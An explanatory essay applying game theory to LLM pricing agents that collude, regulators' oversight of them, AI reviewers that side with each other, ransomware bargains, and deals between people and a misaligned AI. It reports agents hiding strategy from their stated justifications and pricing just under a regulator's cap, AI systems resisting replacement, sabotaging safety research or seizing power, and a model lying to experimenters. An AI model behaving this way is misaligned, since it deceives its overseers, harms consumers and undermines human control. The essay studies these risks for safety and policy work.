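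Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyze a more general model in which two sellers use the same language model, which its developer retrains from time to time. They find that prices always end up competitive if the consistency between the language model's recommendations and its underlying preference is below a critical value. Above that value, either competitive or collusive prices can last, depending on the language model's initial preference. Firms usually want consistent recommendations, but asking for them may also make collusion more likely. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* similarly finds that consumers do worse as rival firms' algorithms become more correlated.

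### Can a regulator step in?

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, and two merchants who each install a pricing agent haven't made one. They may not even know that their agents are colluding. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it said it would not. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that US law on tacit agreements can cover such cases, and that courts could tell firms to avoid anticompetitive algorithms without having to set prices for them.

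Supervising the agents directly gives mixed results. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, 2026) tested three interventions in a market with two AI sellers: recording their behavior, asking them to revise a price once, and vetoing prices. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level. Requests for revision worked best on DeepSeek-Chat V3, whose prices fell below that level. GPT-5.4 mini kept overcharging under all three interventions and priced just below the regulator's cap.

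The agents' explanations did not reliably show what they were doing. Some public justifications left out strategic reasoning that appeared in their private notes, and sometimes the notes didn't reveal the strategy either. A regulator who tested an intervention on one model, or relied on what the agents wrote, could easily misjudge how well it worked.

### A race to confess

Rules can also make cooperation harder. In 1993 the US Department of Justice revised its leniency program to offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses, and to its executives. The other members still face prosecution.

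Suppose the two sellers have been charging 8. At δ = 0.9, the cartel's future is worth 4,000 to each of them. Investigators have a 20% chance of proving the case without help, and a conviction ends the cartel and costs each seller a fine of 10,000. Without leniency, neither seller would confess, since it would only bring the fine on itself. With leniency, their payoffs compared with honest competition are:

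| | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First stays silent** | 1,200, 1,200 | −10,000, 0 |
| **First confesses** | 0, −10,000 | −5,000, −5,000 |

If both confess, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects to lose half the fine. This is a stag hunt in which staying silent corresponds to hunting the stag. Each seller should stay silent only if it is at least 81% sure that the other will. If the chance of conviction rises above 29%, confessing is better whatever the other seller does. At 40%, each would lose 1,600 on average if both stayed silent, but both confess and lose an average of 5,000 each.

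The race to confess depends on rewarding only the first seller to do so. If every seller that confessed escaped the fine, they could all collude until investigators arrived and then confess together. Leniency also weakens cartels before any investigation begins, because a seller that plans to undercut its partners can confess at the same time and avoid a fine.

How well leniency works is difficult to measure because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, instead inferred its effects from the number of cartels discovered. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should jump when the policy begins. If it also deters new ones, discoveries should later fall below their original level. Miller examined all US cartel indictments over 20 years and found a pattern consistent with both effects.

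But the evidence is indirect. The number of cartels discovered would also fall if cartels became better at hiding, and other changes in enforcement could affect the count. The economist Steffen Brenner found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 leniency program made collusion harder, though the Commission significantly revised the program in 2002, near the end of his data.

Laboratory experiments generally find that leniency reduces the number of cartels, but some find that the remaining cartels charge more. In an experiment reported in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2009), antitrust fines without leniency also reduced the number of cartels but raised cartel prices.

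Firms can also exploit leniency programs. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015) show in *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* that if a program links leniency across products, firms may form a "sacrificial" cartel in a minor product and confess to it, which makes convictions in more valuable products less likely.

Leniency also works only if someone knows about the collusion and can prove it. It would do little to stop collusion between two pricing agents that never communicated and whose owners suspect nothing.

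### AI systems that check each other

A company might have a second AI system review the first one's work, or have two systems review the same work. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1% of faults. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict in a fifth of cases, both will miss 2.8%. If it always repeats the verdict, both will miss 10%, the same as one reviewer alone.

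AI systems assigned to check one another have sometimes sided with each other instead. A company that relies on such systems should therefore test whether they are independent, even if they come from different suppliers. It could plant 1,000 known faults and count how many both reviewers miss. If two independent reviewers each miss 10%, both should miss about 10 of the same faults, so a count near 28 would be a clear warning. The test is informative only if the planted faults resemble real ones and the reviewers can't tell them apart.

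The company can also use the theory of cartels to discourage collusion. It can pair reviewers randomly and anonymously, so that they have little opportunity to reward or punish a partner later, and it can reward a reviewer for reporting a fault that its partner let through. Random pairing won't help if the reviewers agree because they learned from similar data. Their agreement, like that of the sellers that kept prices high without punishing anyone, doesn't depend on a threat.

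## When should a defender assume the worst of an attacker?

Two AI reviewers that learned from similar data may happen to miss the same faults, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for faults that reviewers miss. A defender who can't guard everything has to decide what the attacker probably wants, and how much to rely on that guess.

The most cautious approach is minimax planning, which means choosing the plan whose worst possible result is least bad. The defender acts as if the attacker wanted only to harm it, as in a zero-sum game. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's aims, but this approach can be wasteful if the attacker wants something else.

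### One guard, two sites

Suppose a defender has one guard for two sites, and an attacker will strike one of them. If the guard is there, the attack fails and neither side gains or loses anything. Otherwise the payoffs are:

| | Defender loses | Attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Unguarded hit on A** | 10 | 2 |
| **Unguarded hit on B** | 4 | 6 |

A guard who always stood at A would leave B open to a loss of 4, and one who always stood at B would leave A open to a loss of 10. The defender can do better by choosing the guard's position at random each day. If the guard is at A with probability *p*, the expected loss is 10(1 − *p*) from an attack on A and 4*p* from an attack on B. These are equal when *p* is 10/14, or about 0.71, and the defender then expects to lose about 2.86 wherever the attacker strikes.

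No plan can guarantee the defender an average loss below 2.86, because an attacker who wants only to do harm can attack A two times in seven, and the defender then loses that much on average wherever the guard stands. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves, the smallest average loss one player can guarantee equals the largest the other can force.

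This attacker, however, cares more about B. It gains 2(1 − *p*) on average by attacking A and 6*p* by attacking B, so it prefers B whenever *p* is above 0.25. A defender who knows this can guard A just over a quarter of the time and B the rest of the time. The attacker still chooses B, which is usually guarded, and the defender's expected loss falls to about 1.

If the defender has misjudged the attacker's aims and the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, it will hit A instead, and the expected loss will be about 7.5. Let *q* be the chance of this. The average loss from planning for the supposed aims is then 1 + 6.5*q*, which is less than 2.86 only if *q* is below about 0.29. In this example, a defender should therefore assume the worst unless it is at least 71% sure what the attacker wants. No intermediate plan has a lower average loss than the better of these two.

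The example is a security game, a type of Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. The attacker knows how often the guard is at each site but not where he will be today. If the attacker couldn't observe those frequencies, guarding A a quarter of the time would still be the defender's equilibrium strategy, but the attacker would hit A two times in seven and the expected loss would be 2.86 again, so this defender gains by letting the attacker watch. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) covers the harder case where the defender doesn't know how much the attacker can see.

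### Patrols at airports and harbors

In 2007 Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR, which solves a larger game of this kind, to place police checkpoints on the roads into the airport. The police also used it to schedule dog patrols in the eight terminals. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) lists several successors, including one that has assigned US air marshals to flights since 2009 and one that schedules Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York and other ports.

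*Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, by Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, reports that security experts gave the Los Angeles team formulas for the payoffs, based on such things as passenger numbers, the cost of the buildings and the publicity an attack would bring. The program also allows for several types of attacker, from well-funded international terrorists to amateurs. It therefore depends less on any single guess about the attacker's aims, but the experts could still have left out the type that eventually attacks.

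Part of the benefit comes from being unpredictable. The airport police had previously rotated their checkpoints with some random changes, but they never used the same spot two days in a row, which a patient observer could have noticed. In simulations using airport data, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six teams that went to terminals at random, although the simulated attackers behaved exactly as the model assumed.

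Evidence from real patrols is harder to interpret, partly because nobody can count the attacks that were deterred. Los Angeles checkpoints turned up 30 drug offenses in 2008, ARMOR's first full year, compared with 4 in an earlier period of 15 months. But the number of checkpoints had also changed, and drug offenses are weak evidence of whether terrorists were deterred. In Boston, Coast Guard patrols used to peak on one day of the week and drop on another, and the new schedule removed this pattern. A Coast Guard team that assesses the port from a terrorist's point of view thought that deterrence had improved.

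These methods are easier to test on offenses that happen every day. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes a trial of fare inspections on the Los Angeles Metro as the largest field evaluation of security games, by duration and by number of officers. It also reports that defenders did better when their plans allowed for attackers who reason imperfectly. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) addresses delays to officers on the same trains, after which a fixed schedule is of little use.

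Poaching also leaves plenty of evidence. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports that rangers in Cambodia removed more than 1,000 snares in one month while testing a system that predicts where poachers will strike. Rangers find snares only where they look, so their records are biased. The researchers designed the patrol plans to account for the uncertainty in each prediction.

### Attackers who miscalculate

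When the guard is at A exactly a quarter of the time, the attacker gains equally from either site. Standard models assume that an indifferent attacker picks the target that suits the defender. Sinha and colleagues consider this reasonable because the defender can usually make the attacker prefer that target with a tiny change. This is why the plan above guards A *just over* a quarter of the time.

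Most randomized plans have this weakness. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that if the payoffs are drawn at random, the defender's best commitment is almost certain to be either a fixed action or a randomized plan to which the attacker has another reply that is just as good for the attacker but worse for the defender. In the two-site example, that reply is to attack A, which raises the loss from 1 to 7.5. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

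Real attackers won't reliably notice tiny differences between targets. One way to model this is quantal response, in which an attacker is more likely to choose a better target but not certain to. Suppose each extra point of expected gain makes the attacker about 2.7 times as likely to choose a target. If the guard is at A just over a quarter of the time, the attacker picks each site about equally often and the defender loses about 4.25 on average, much more than the 2.86 that minimax planning guarantees. The best plan against this attacker is to guard A about half the time. The attacker then hits B 88% of the time, and the expected loss is 2.36.

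A completely random attacker would be less dangerous, since the defender could always guard A and lose only 2 on average. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated computer networks where the defender places decoys. Moderately error-prone attackers did the most damage. Plans that allowed for mistakes did 46% to 175% better than plans for a perfect attacker, even when they were based on a wrong estimate of how error-prone the attacker was.

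Rahman and colleagues attributed this advantage mainly to ties. When a network contains several identical servers, the standard analysis assumes the attacker will choose the one that best suits the defender. But the simulated attackers followed decision rules that the researchers had written, so the percentages may not apply to real break-ins.

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) examines whether a defender should try to predict attackers' mistakes or just limit the damage from them. It tested 547 people in 11,102 games. In the main experiment, each player chose one of eight targets to attack, knowing how likely each was to have one of the three guards. An existing method, MATCH, limits the damage by ensuring that an attacker's mistake never lowers the defender's payoff by more than it lowers the attacker's.

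The table applies these approaches to the two-site example.

| The defender plans for | Share of time at A | Loss if B is hit | Loss if A is hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure malice** | 71% | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| **Any mistake, with limited damage (MATCH)** | 55% | 2.18 | 4.55 |
| **Frequent mistakes (quantal response)** | 50% | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| **The attacker's real aims, with no mistakes** | just over 25% | 1.00 | 7.50 |

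Nguyen and colleagues found that people seemed to weigh the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty separately, instead of combining them into an expected gain. A model based on this finding fitted players' choices in 51% of the test games, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. Planning with the new model did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 games and significantly worse in one. When the researchers improved MATCH using the same model, its rival's lead narrowed to 5 games to 3. Knowing what attackers pay attention to seems to matter more than the choice between the two approaches.

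Most of the players were online workers playing for small bonuses. The researchers also tested current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. These players were more rational, but defenders still did better by planning for mistakes than by planning for a perfect attacker.

A defender can be pessimistic about an attacker's aims without being pessimistic about its skill. For example, the Coast Guard's program in Boston modeled the game as zero-sum, but with an attacker who would make mistakes.

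### Paying a ransom

Unlike the attackers and defenders discussed so far, the two sides in a ransomware attack have something to trade. Criminals break into an organization's computers and encrypt its files, steal copies of them, or both. They then sell the victim a key to unlock the files or a promise to delete the copies. The victim pays first and no court will enforce the deal, so the gang could take the money and do nothing. But if other victims hear that it did, they will have less reason to pay.

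Suppose a gang earns 100 from each attack and, after each one, has an 80% chance of being able to carry out another. Its expected future income is 0.8 × 100/(1 − 0.8) = 400. Suppose it could also get another 50 by demanding a second payment, but would lose all its later income if people found out. It should keep its word when the chance of discovery is at least 50/400, or 1 in 8.

A victim can usually tell within hours whether a decryption key works, but nobody can check that a gang has deleted every copy of a stolen file. If keeping the copies is worth just 10 to the gang, a 2% chance of discovery won't deter it.

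In February 2024 police from several countries seized the servers of LockBit, one of the largest ransomware gangs, and found data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to extortion, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that many advisers had recommended paying, arguing that LockBit had a strong financial incentive to keep its promises. That incentive gave LockBit a reason not to publish the data, since victims would have noticed, but no reason to delete it.

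LockBit did lose business afterward. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it listed fewer victims in each successive quarter of 2026. Researchers think some of its affiliates, the freelancers who carry out attacks for a share of the ransom, had moved to rival gangs and did not return. We can't tell how much of the decline was due to broken promises, because the police operation also gave affiliates a good reason to leave.

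In February 2024, an affiliate of the gang ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States. Andrew Witty, the chief executive of its parent company UnitedHealth, told a Senate committee that the company had paid a ransom of $22 million. ALPHV then shut down, apparently without giving the affiliate its share. The affiliate said it still had the stolen data, and in April another gang, RansomHub, demanded a second payment.

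ALPHV seems to have treated this payment as its last round. The FBI had already disrupted the gang in December 2023, so it may not have expected much future income. But even if ALPHV had been honest, it could not have guaranteed that the stolen data would be deleted, because someone else had a copy.

In December 2024 a hacker stole records on students and teachers from PowerSchool, which makes software for schools. PowerSchool also paid after receiving assurances that the data would be deleted, but in May 2025 someone used the same data to threaten individual school districts. A 19-year-old student pleaded guilty to charges over the original theft. A lone hacker has less reason than an established gang to protect a reputation among future victims.

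Payment can fail even if the gang intends to keep its promise. In June 2026 a gang called Icarus stole customer data from the software company Klue. According to Coveware, someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group turned out to have samples of the data and the victims' names. In another case, described in Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), leaked chat logs from a gang that targets law firms identified several victims who had paid to keep their breaches secret.

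### Who still pays

Ransomware victims pay much less often than they used to. The share who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025, according to figures from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The security firm GuidePoint found a similar fall among its own clients, from 50% in the third quarter of 2025 to just under 21% a year later. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, notes that the newer figure comes from only 29 cases, about six of which ended in payment.

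The decline is less clear among victims who need a decryption key. In a survey by the security firm Sophos (2026), 48% of organizations whose data was encrypted paid a ransom, about the same as the average for the past four years. Among Coveware's clients, only 15% of victims of data theft alone paid in the second quarter of 2026, a record low. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% paid in early 2021, when the gang CL0P carried out its first mass theft of this kind. Coveware reports a slight rise in payment rates in the third quarter of 2026 but considers this normal variation.

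These figures fit the theory, since victims pay more often for a promise they can check. But the samples differ, and part of the gap has a simpler explanation. An organization that can't operate without its files would gain more from a working key than from silence, even if gangs always kept both promises. Coveware also points out that paying for silence rarely removes the legal duty to report a breach.

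An organization whose files are locked by ransomware would rather deal with a gang that always sends the key after payment. But such a gang collects more ransoms, which pay for attacks on others, so future victims would be better off if the gang had a reputation for cheating.

### Where reciprocity breaks down

A ransomware gang keeps a promise only if it has something to lose by breaking it. The same is true of any attacker that holds back because it expects something in return. Let *G* be what the attacker gains by defecting and *L* the future income it would lose if everyone who could punish it did so. It will hold back if

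*s* × *a* × *L* ≥ *G*,

where *s* is the share of the loss that it can't escape by changing its name. The other factor, *a*, is how much more likely people are to blame the attacker when it is guilty than when it is innocent. With the ransomware figures above, *L* is 400 and *G* is 50, so *s* × *a* must be at least 1/8.

A gang can bring *s* below this level by changing its name. Suppose a gang that starts again under a new name earns 70 instead of 100 from each of its next two attacks, and then recovers completely. The change costs it 0.8 × 30 + 0.64 × 30 = 43, or about 11% of *L*. This is less than the 50 it gains by cheating, so the gang should cheat and adopt a new name. Pogorelec reports that 117 ransomware names claimed victims in the third quarter of 2026, 42 of them for the first time. One, Orova, appeared in July and listed 35 victims in August but only two in September. Some of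 the new names may belong to old gangs.

AI probably makes it easier for a gang to change its name. The gang can use a language model to rewrite its malware, build a new website and negotiate in a different style. A long record of keeping promises would be harder to fake, so victims can still protect themselves to some extent by treating every new name as unreliable.

Attribution can fail even if nobody changes names. If people blame a gang 60% of the time when it is guilty and 50% of the time when it is innocent, *a* is only 0.1, and the gang gains little by behaving well. In September 2026, someone using the name ShinyHunters reportedly broke into CL0P's website and demanded money and an apology. According to Pogorelec, researchers questioned whether rivals had borrowed the name. Investigators often look for habits in an attacker's code and language, which AI-written code and messages may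 hide. But defenders can also use AI to compare attacks, so it isn't clear which side benefits more.

Threatening an attacker's future income does not deter it if *G* is greater than *L*. ALPHV may have been in this position when it received $22 million. The problem is worse when a successful attack also destroys the defender's ability to retaliate, because *L* then falls as *G* rises. An attacker can also make one attack decisive by hitting many victims at once. In its mass thefts, CL0P buys the details of an unknown flaw in widely used software and steals from as many organizations as it can before anyone notices. AI agents that can attack hundreds of victims in parallel would let an attacker take more in the same time.

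A defender may also face many attackers, any one of which can do the damage. If each of ten gangs is 99% likely to spare hospitals, there is a 90% chance that they all will. With 117 equally restrained gangs, the chance is only 31%. The market has been moving toward more attackers, with the ten most active gangs' share of listed victims falling from 71% in the first quarter of 2026 to 49% in the third.

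AI is likely to increase the number of attackers further, because it reduces the skill and labor an attack takes. Connolly (2026) mentions growing concern about AI alongside record ransomware activity in *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026*, but the rise in attacks doesn't show how much AI contributed to it. According to Hinton, GuidePoint thinks risk models based on attackers' effort need revisiting. Small organizations that used to be safe because they weren't worth the effort may no longer be safe.

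Where reciprocity fails for these reasons, a defender should prefer measures that work whatever the attacker wants or promises. An organization with a tested offline backup can restore its files without the attacker's decryption key. A backup can't undo the theft of records, but the organization can reduce what an attacker can steal by deleting records it no longer needs.

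## Could people and a misaligned AI keep a bargain?

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers or users do not want. Under present law, it has even less to lose by breaking a promise than a ransomware gang does, because it can't own money or enforce a contract, and the company that owns it may delete or retrain it at any time. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this legal position pushes people and AI systems toward violent conflict. They propose letting such systems make contracts, own property and sue.

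### Why each side would attack

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, consider AI systems that are about as capable as people, make long-term plans and anticipate what others will do. People can attack such a system by shutting it down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI can attack by permanently taking away people's power to do this. Either side can instead leave the other alone. In each pair of payoffs, the AI's comes first.

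| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves people alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

The numbers rest on four assumptions. A successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used. Attacking uses up some resources, destroys others and may fail. It is better to attack than to have to defend. Finally, a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. The two sides' combined payoff therefore falls from 6,000 in peace to 5,000 after a one-sided attack and 2,000 after a mutual one.

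This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains 2,000 by attacking if the other holds back and 1,000 if the other attacks, so both attack. The prospect of meeting again helped in the spy swap, but it doesn't help here because a successful attacker leaves nobody able to retaliate, which also gives each side a reason to strike as hard as it can.

People and a misaligned AI can come into conflict without either hating the other. A company would rather run a system whose goals overlap with its own by 80% than one whose goals overlap by 40%, so it will want to replace the less aligned system. That system can't achieve its goals once the company replaces it, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people another reason to shut it down.

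Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the two sides might start in a different game, such as a stag hunt. They use the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The choice also helps their case for AI rights, since granting those rights looks less risky if war is otherwise almost certain.

### Why penalties and protection fall short

An AI that already expects people to delete it has no reason to fear legal punishment for harming them.

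The law could also forbid companies to delete a misaligned system. A company could still make the system work almost entirely for the company's own ends, which Salib and Goldstein call exploiting it. They give these payoffs:

| | People leave the AI alone | People exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI obeys** | 3,000, 3,000 | 1,500, 3,500 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

An exploited AI now does better by obeying than by attacking, and people do better by exploiting an obedient AI than by leaving it alone. The only equilibrium is therefore peaceful, but it depends on people exploiting the AI. If they left it alone, the AI would gain by attacking them.

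The protection in effect moves 1,500 from people to the AI when people are aggressive and the AI is not. To make obedience worthwhile, the law has to move more than 1,000. It also has to leave people with more than 3,000, or they would prefer to leave the AI alone, and the AI would attack. Both conditions can hold only if a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000. If it is worth 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no amount of protection produces this peace.

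The AI also has reason to expect people to withdraw this kind of protection, because it takes from them whatever it gives the AI. If the AI is growing stronger, people also face the commitment problem of a declining state, which has a reason to attack while it still can.

### What trade would change

People and the AI could sign an agreement never to attack each other, but after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Courts can enforce smaller bargains, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes.

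In Salib and Goldstein's model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. Without enforceable contracts, one side could get 5 by taking the goods or the money and giving nothing back, so neither would keep the bargain and each would get 1. If the victim can sue, a one-sided breach leaves each side with 2, so both prefer to keep the bargain. The AI also needs property rights to keep what it earns. It needs the right to sue for damage because otherwise people could dictate terms by threatening to destroy it.

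A gain of 3 looks trivial beside 5,000, but trade can go on indefinitely and an attack ends it. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001. If V is the total value of trading to each side, the game becomes:

| | People trade | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI trades** | V, V | 0, 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Once V is above 5,000, neither side gains by attacking a partner that wants to trade.

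The figure of 1,667 means less than it seems to, because in the model a player gets 5,000 in total no matter when it attacks, as if it had to give back everything it had earned by trading. An AI that could keep its earnings would compare the 5,000 only with the trades still to come. If it values each trade at δ times the one before, those trades are worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only when δ is 0.9994. At 0.999 they are worth 3,000, so the AI would gain more by attacking. When δ is below 0.9994, no number of trades is enough, although Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed.

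If the AI values next year's gains at 90% of this year's, the condition holds when trade brings it at least 500 a year, a tenth of what it would get by attacking. If it values them at 50%, trade has to bring it at least 2,500 a year.

An AI that cares only about the near future, or that expects its owner to replace it within months, would therefore be a poor partner. The right to sue over its destruction could help in the second case, because it makes the AI more likely to be around for later trades.

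Even when V is above 5,000, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, so the two sides are in a stag hunt. The AI should trade only if it thinks people will trade too with a probability of at least 1,000/(V − 4,000). That minimum is 99.9% when V is 5,001, 50% when V is 6,000, and about 17% when V is 10,000.

This is why Salib and Goldstein think the law would matter even if it could not change the payoffs. It could serve as a focal point, an outcome that each side expects the other to choose because it stands out. By granting rights, people would show that they understood the gains from trade and meant to pursue them. Salib and Goldstein propose granting the rights well before AI systems become dangerous, as soon as the systems can use them for their own benefit. People would then be paying for work they could have taken by force, which would be more convincing evidence of their intentions than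 a promise.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But human trading partners usually continue to need each other, while an AI might stop needing people.

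### Would people have anything left to sell?

An AI could buy land, machines and energy from people, but only until it owned as much of these as it wanted. After that, people would have to sell it their labor instead. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could do this even if the AI were better at every task, because of comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up to do a job.

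In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

An AI can copy itself, so it would probably run short of computer chips or energy rather than time. Suppose it wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and chips are scarce. It could save chips for the search by paying people to maintain its servers, since people don't need advanced chips to live.

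The argument fails if energy is scarce. Suppose that keeping a worker alive and equipped takes 50 kilowatt-hours a day, and the AI's robots could do the same work with 5. The AI would lose 45 kilowatt-hours a day by employing the worker. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They think a more capable AI might remove the shortage instead, for example by developing nuclear fusion.

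Salib and Goldstein (2024) wrote in an earlier summary, *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, that the incentives fail only when people no longer have any meaningful comparative advantage. This is too optimistic. Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no trade, but the AI's alternative is to attack and take everything people own. People could be worth hiring and still produce less than the AI would gain by taking the resources they live on.

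### How strong is the AI, and how many are there?

Salib and Goldstein expect rights to matter only for systems of moderate power. People can control a weaker system without a bargain, and a much stronger one could defeat them while losing almost nothing.

In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better with a peaceful split that gave each more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95% and the damage fell to 2%, it could expect 93% from fighting, and people would have to offer it nearly everything to avoid a war. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach this point, because it would have to win before people could destroy the resources it wanted.

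They also treat humanity as a single player, although they note that a company keeps the benefits of shutting down a misaligned system while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. A company might therefore shut down a system even when doing so would leave people as a whole worse off. This is a reason to change the law, since the law can restrain the company.

The AI side may not be a single player either. Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of copies with identical goals could count as one decision-maker if they could coordinate. If many systems have different goals, peace requires every system that could do great damage to prefer trade. A court that fines an AI must also decide which copies pay. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Salib discusses how to count AIs and whether giving them rights would lead to wars between them.

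### Would people respect the rights?

A legislature could tax away whatever an AI earned, and the temptation to do this would grow as the AI became richer. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants often have no vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless. A government that did would lose the benefits of trading with them.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives reasons to think that AI systems' property would be less secure than foreigners' property. People who let a government confiscate a foreigner's property may worry that theirs will be next, but they could more easily draw a line between people and machines and respect only people's property. They may also not care about an AI's interests, or not expect to gain much from trading with it later.

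The most serious objection is that rights could speed up the loss of human control. An AI could spend its earnings on chips, weapons or political influence. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett presents legal rights as an alternative to tighter control, but he admits that granting rights to systems that show signs of misalignment looks risky and would probably be very unpopular.

Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would increase the danger if they made an AI that people might have defeated too strong to defeat. They answer that, without rights, such an AI would already have attacked, so at worst the rights delay the conflict. This answer assumes the prisoner's dilemma they started with. If people could have kept the AI contained, or if it would have left them alone, the rights create a new danger. Delay is also harmful if the AI gains more strength from it than people do.

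To reduce this risk, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to privacy, to copy themselves freely or to improve their own abilities. They would also forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, and require them to report how they use computing power. An AI with property can be fined, so these duties would have some force. They would base the penalty on how far a violation helped the AI escape control, since the violation might not have caused any harm yet. They also suggest preparing a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI much more than people.

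Such a bargain requires good monitoring, and a hidden program is much harder to find than a battleship. Fines also won't deter an AI that expects to win before anyone can collect them.

Salib and Goldstein think people could probably take the rights back. If an AI tried to seize power and failed, they expect people to unite against sharing the world with AIs, whatever the law said. But if people would revoke the rights that easily, an AI has less reason to rely on them. It could still rely on them if people would revoke them only after an attack. Even then, an AI that had behaved well might expect to lose its rights because another AI attacked.

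### Smaller deals

Some researchers want to start with individual bargains that need no new legal rights. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concerns systems that secretly pursue their own goals but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system might admit that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research or report security flaws. In return, its developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees would spend it on what the AI wanted, as long as that was harmless.

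Suppose an AI values control of everything at 100 and has a 1% chance of getting it, so that chance is worth 1 to it. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that people will keep their word, an offer of 5 is worth 2, and it should accept. A later system with a 30% chance of taking control would need an offer of more than 75. An AI with modest wants might settle for much less, but if an AI always wants more, people can offer it enough only while its chance of taking control is small.

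A weak system could instead help a stronger successor take control and hope for a reward. Redwood Research considers this a poor alternative, because the successor may have different goals and can't agree to anything before it exists, whereas people can make an offer now.

The foundation has much the same role as the third party that held the deposits in the spy swap, because the AI would have to trust the trustees rather than the company. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for identifying an AI's motives and could check the records of what it had done. The arrangement would have little value to an AI that strongly preferred to be paid now.

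*A taxonomy of barriers* describes several other ways in which these deals could fail:

- **Authority:** A company can't promise a share of the distant future on behalf of everyone who will live in it.
- **Timing:** If AI improves very quickly, there may be little time between systems that are too weak to need a deal and systems that are too strong to accept one.
- **Deception:** Developers can train false beliefs into a model, so it may not be able to tell a real offer from a test.
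- **Payment:** An AI might want to be paid in computing power or freedoms that would make a takeover easier.

The same essay therefore favors deals that both sides can complete and check quickly. For example, an AI could reveal a flaw it had secretly left in some code and immediately receive a payment that nobody could take back. A promise never to seize power is worth much less, because people may be unable to check it until it is too late.

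There is little experimental evidence on whether models respond to such offers. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a test by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads work on model welfare at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to know whether Claude 3 Opus would stop lying to experimenters about tasks it disliked if it could object openly. In one version, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But the money made no more difference than the chance to take Claude's objections to Fish.

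Claude therefore responded to being offered a way to object, but the result doesn't show that payment can change a model's behavior. It is also weak evidence about how a more capable system with dangerous aims would act, since that system would risk much more by revealing them. Salib told Transformer that even a successful deal could be bad for the AI, because its developers might respond to a confession by modifying it or refusing to release it.

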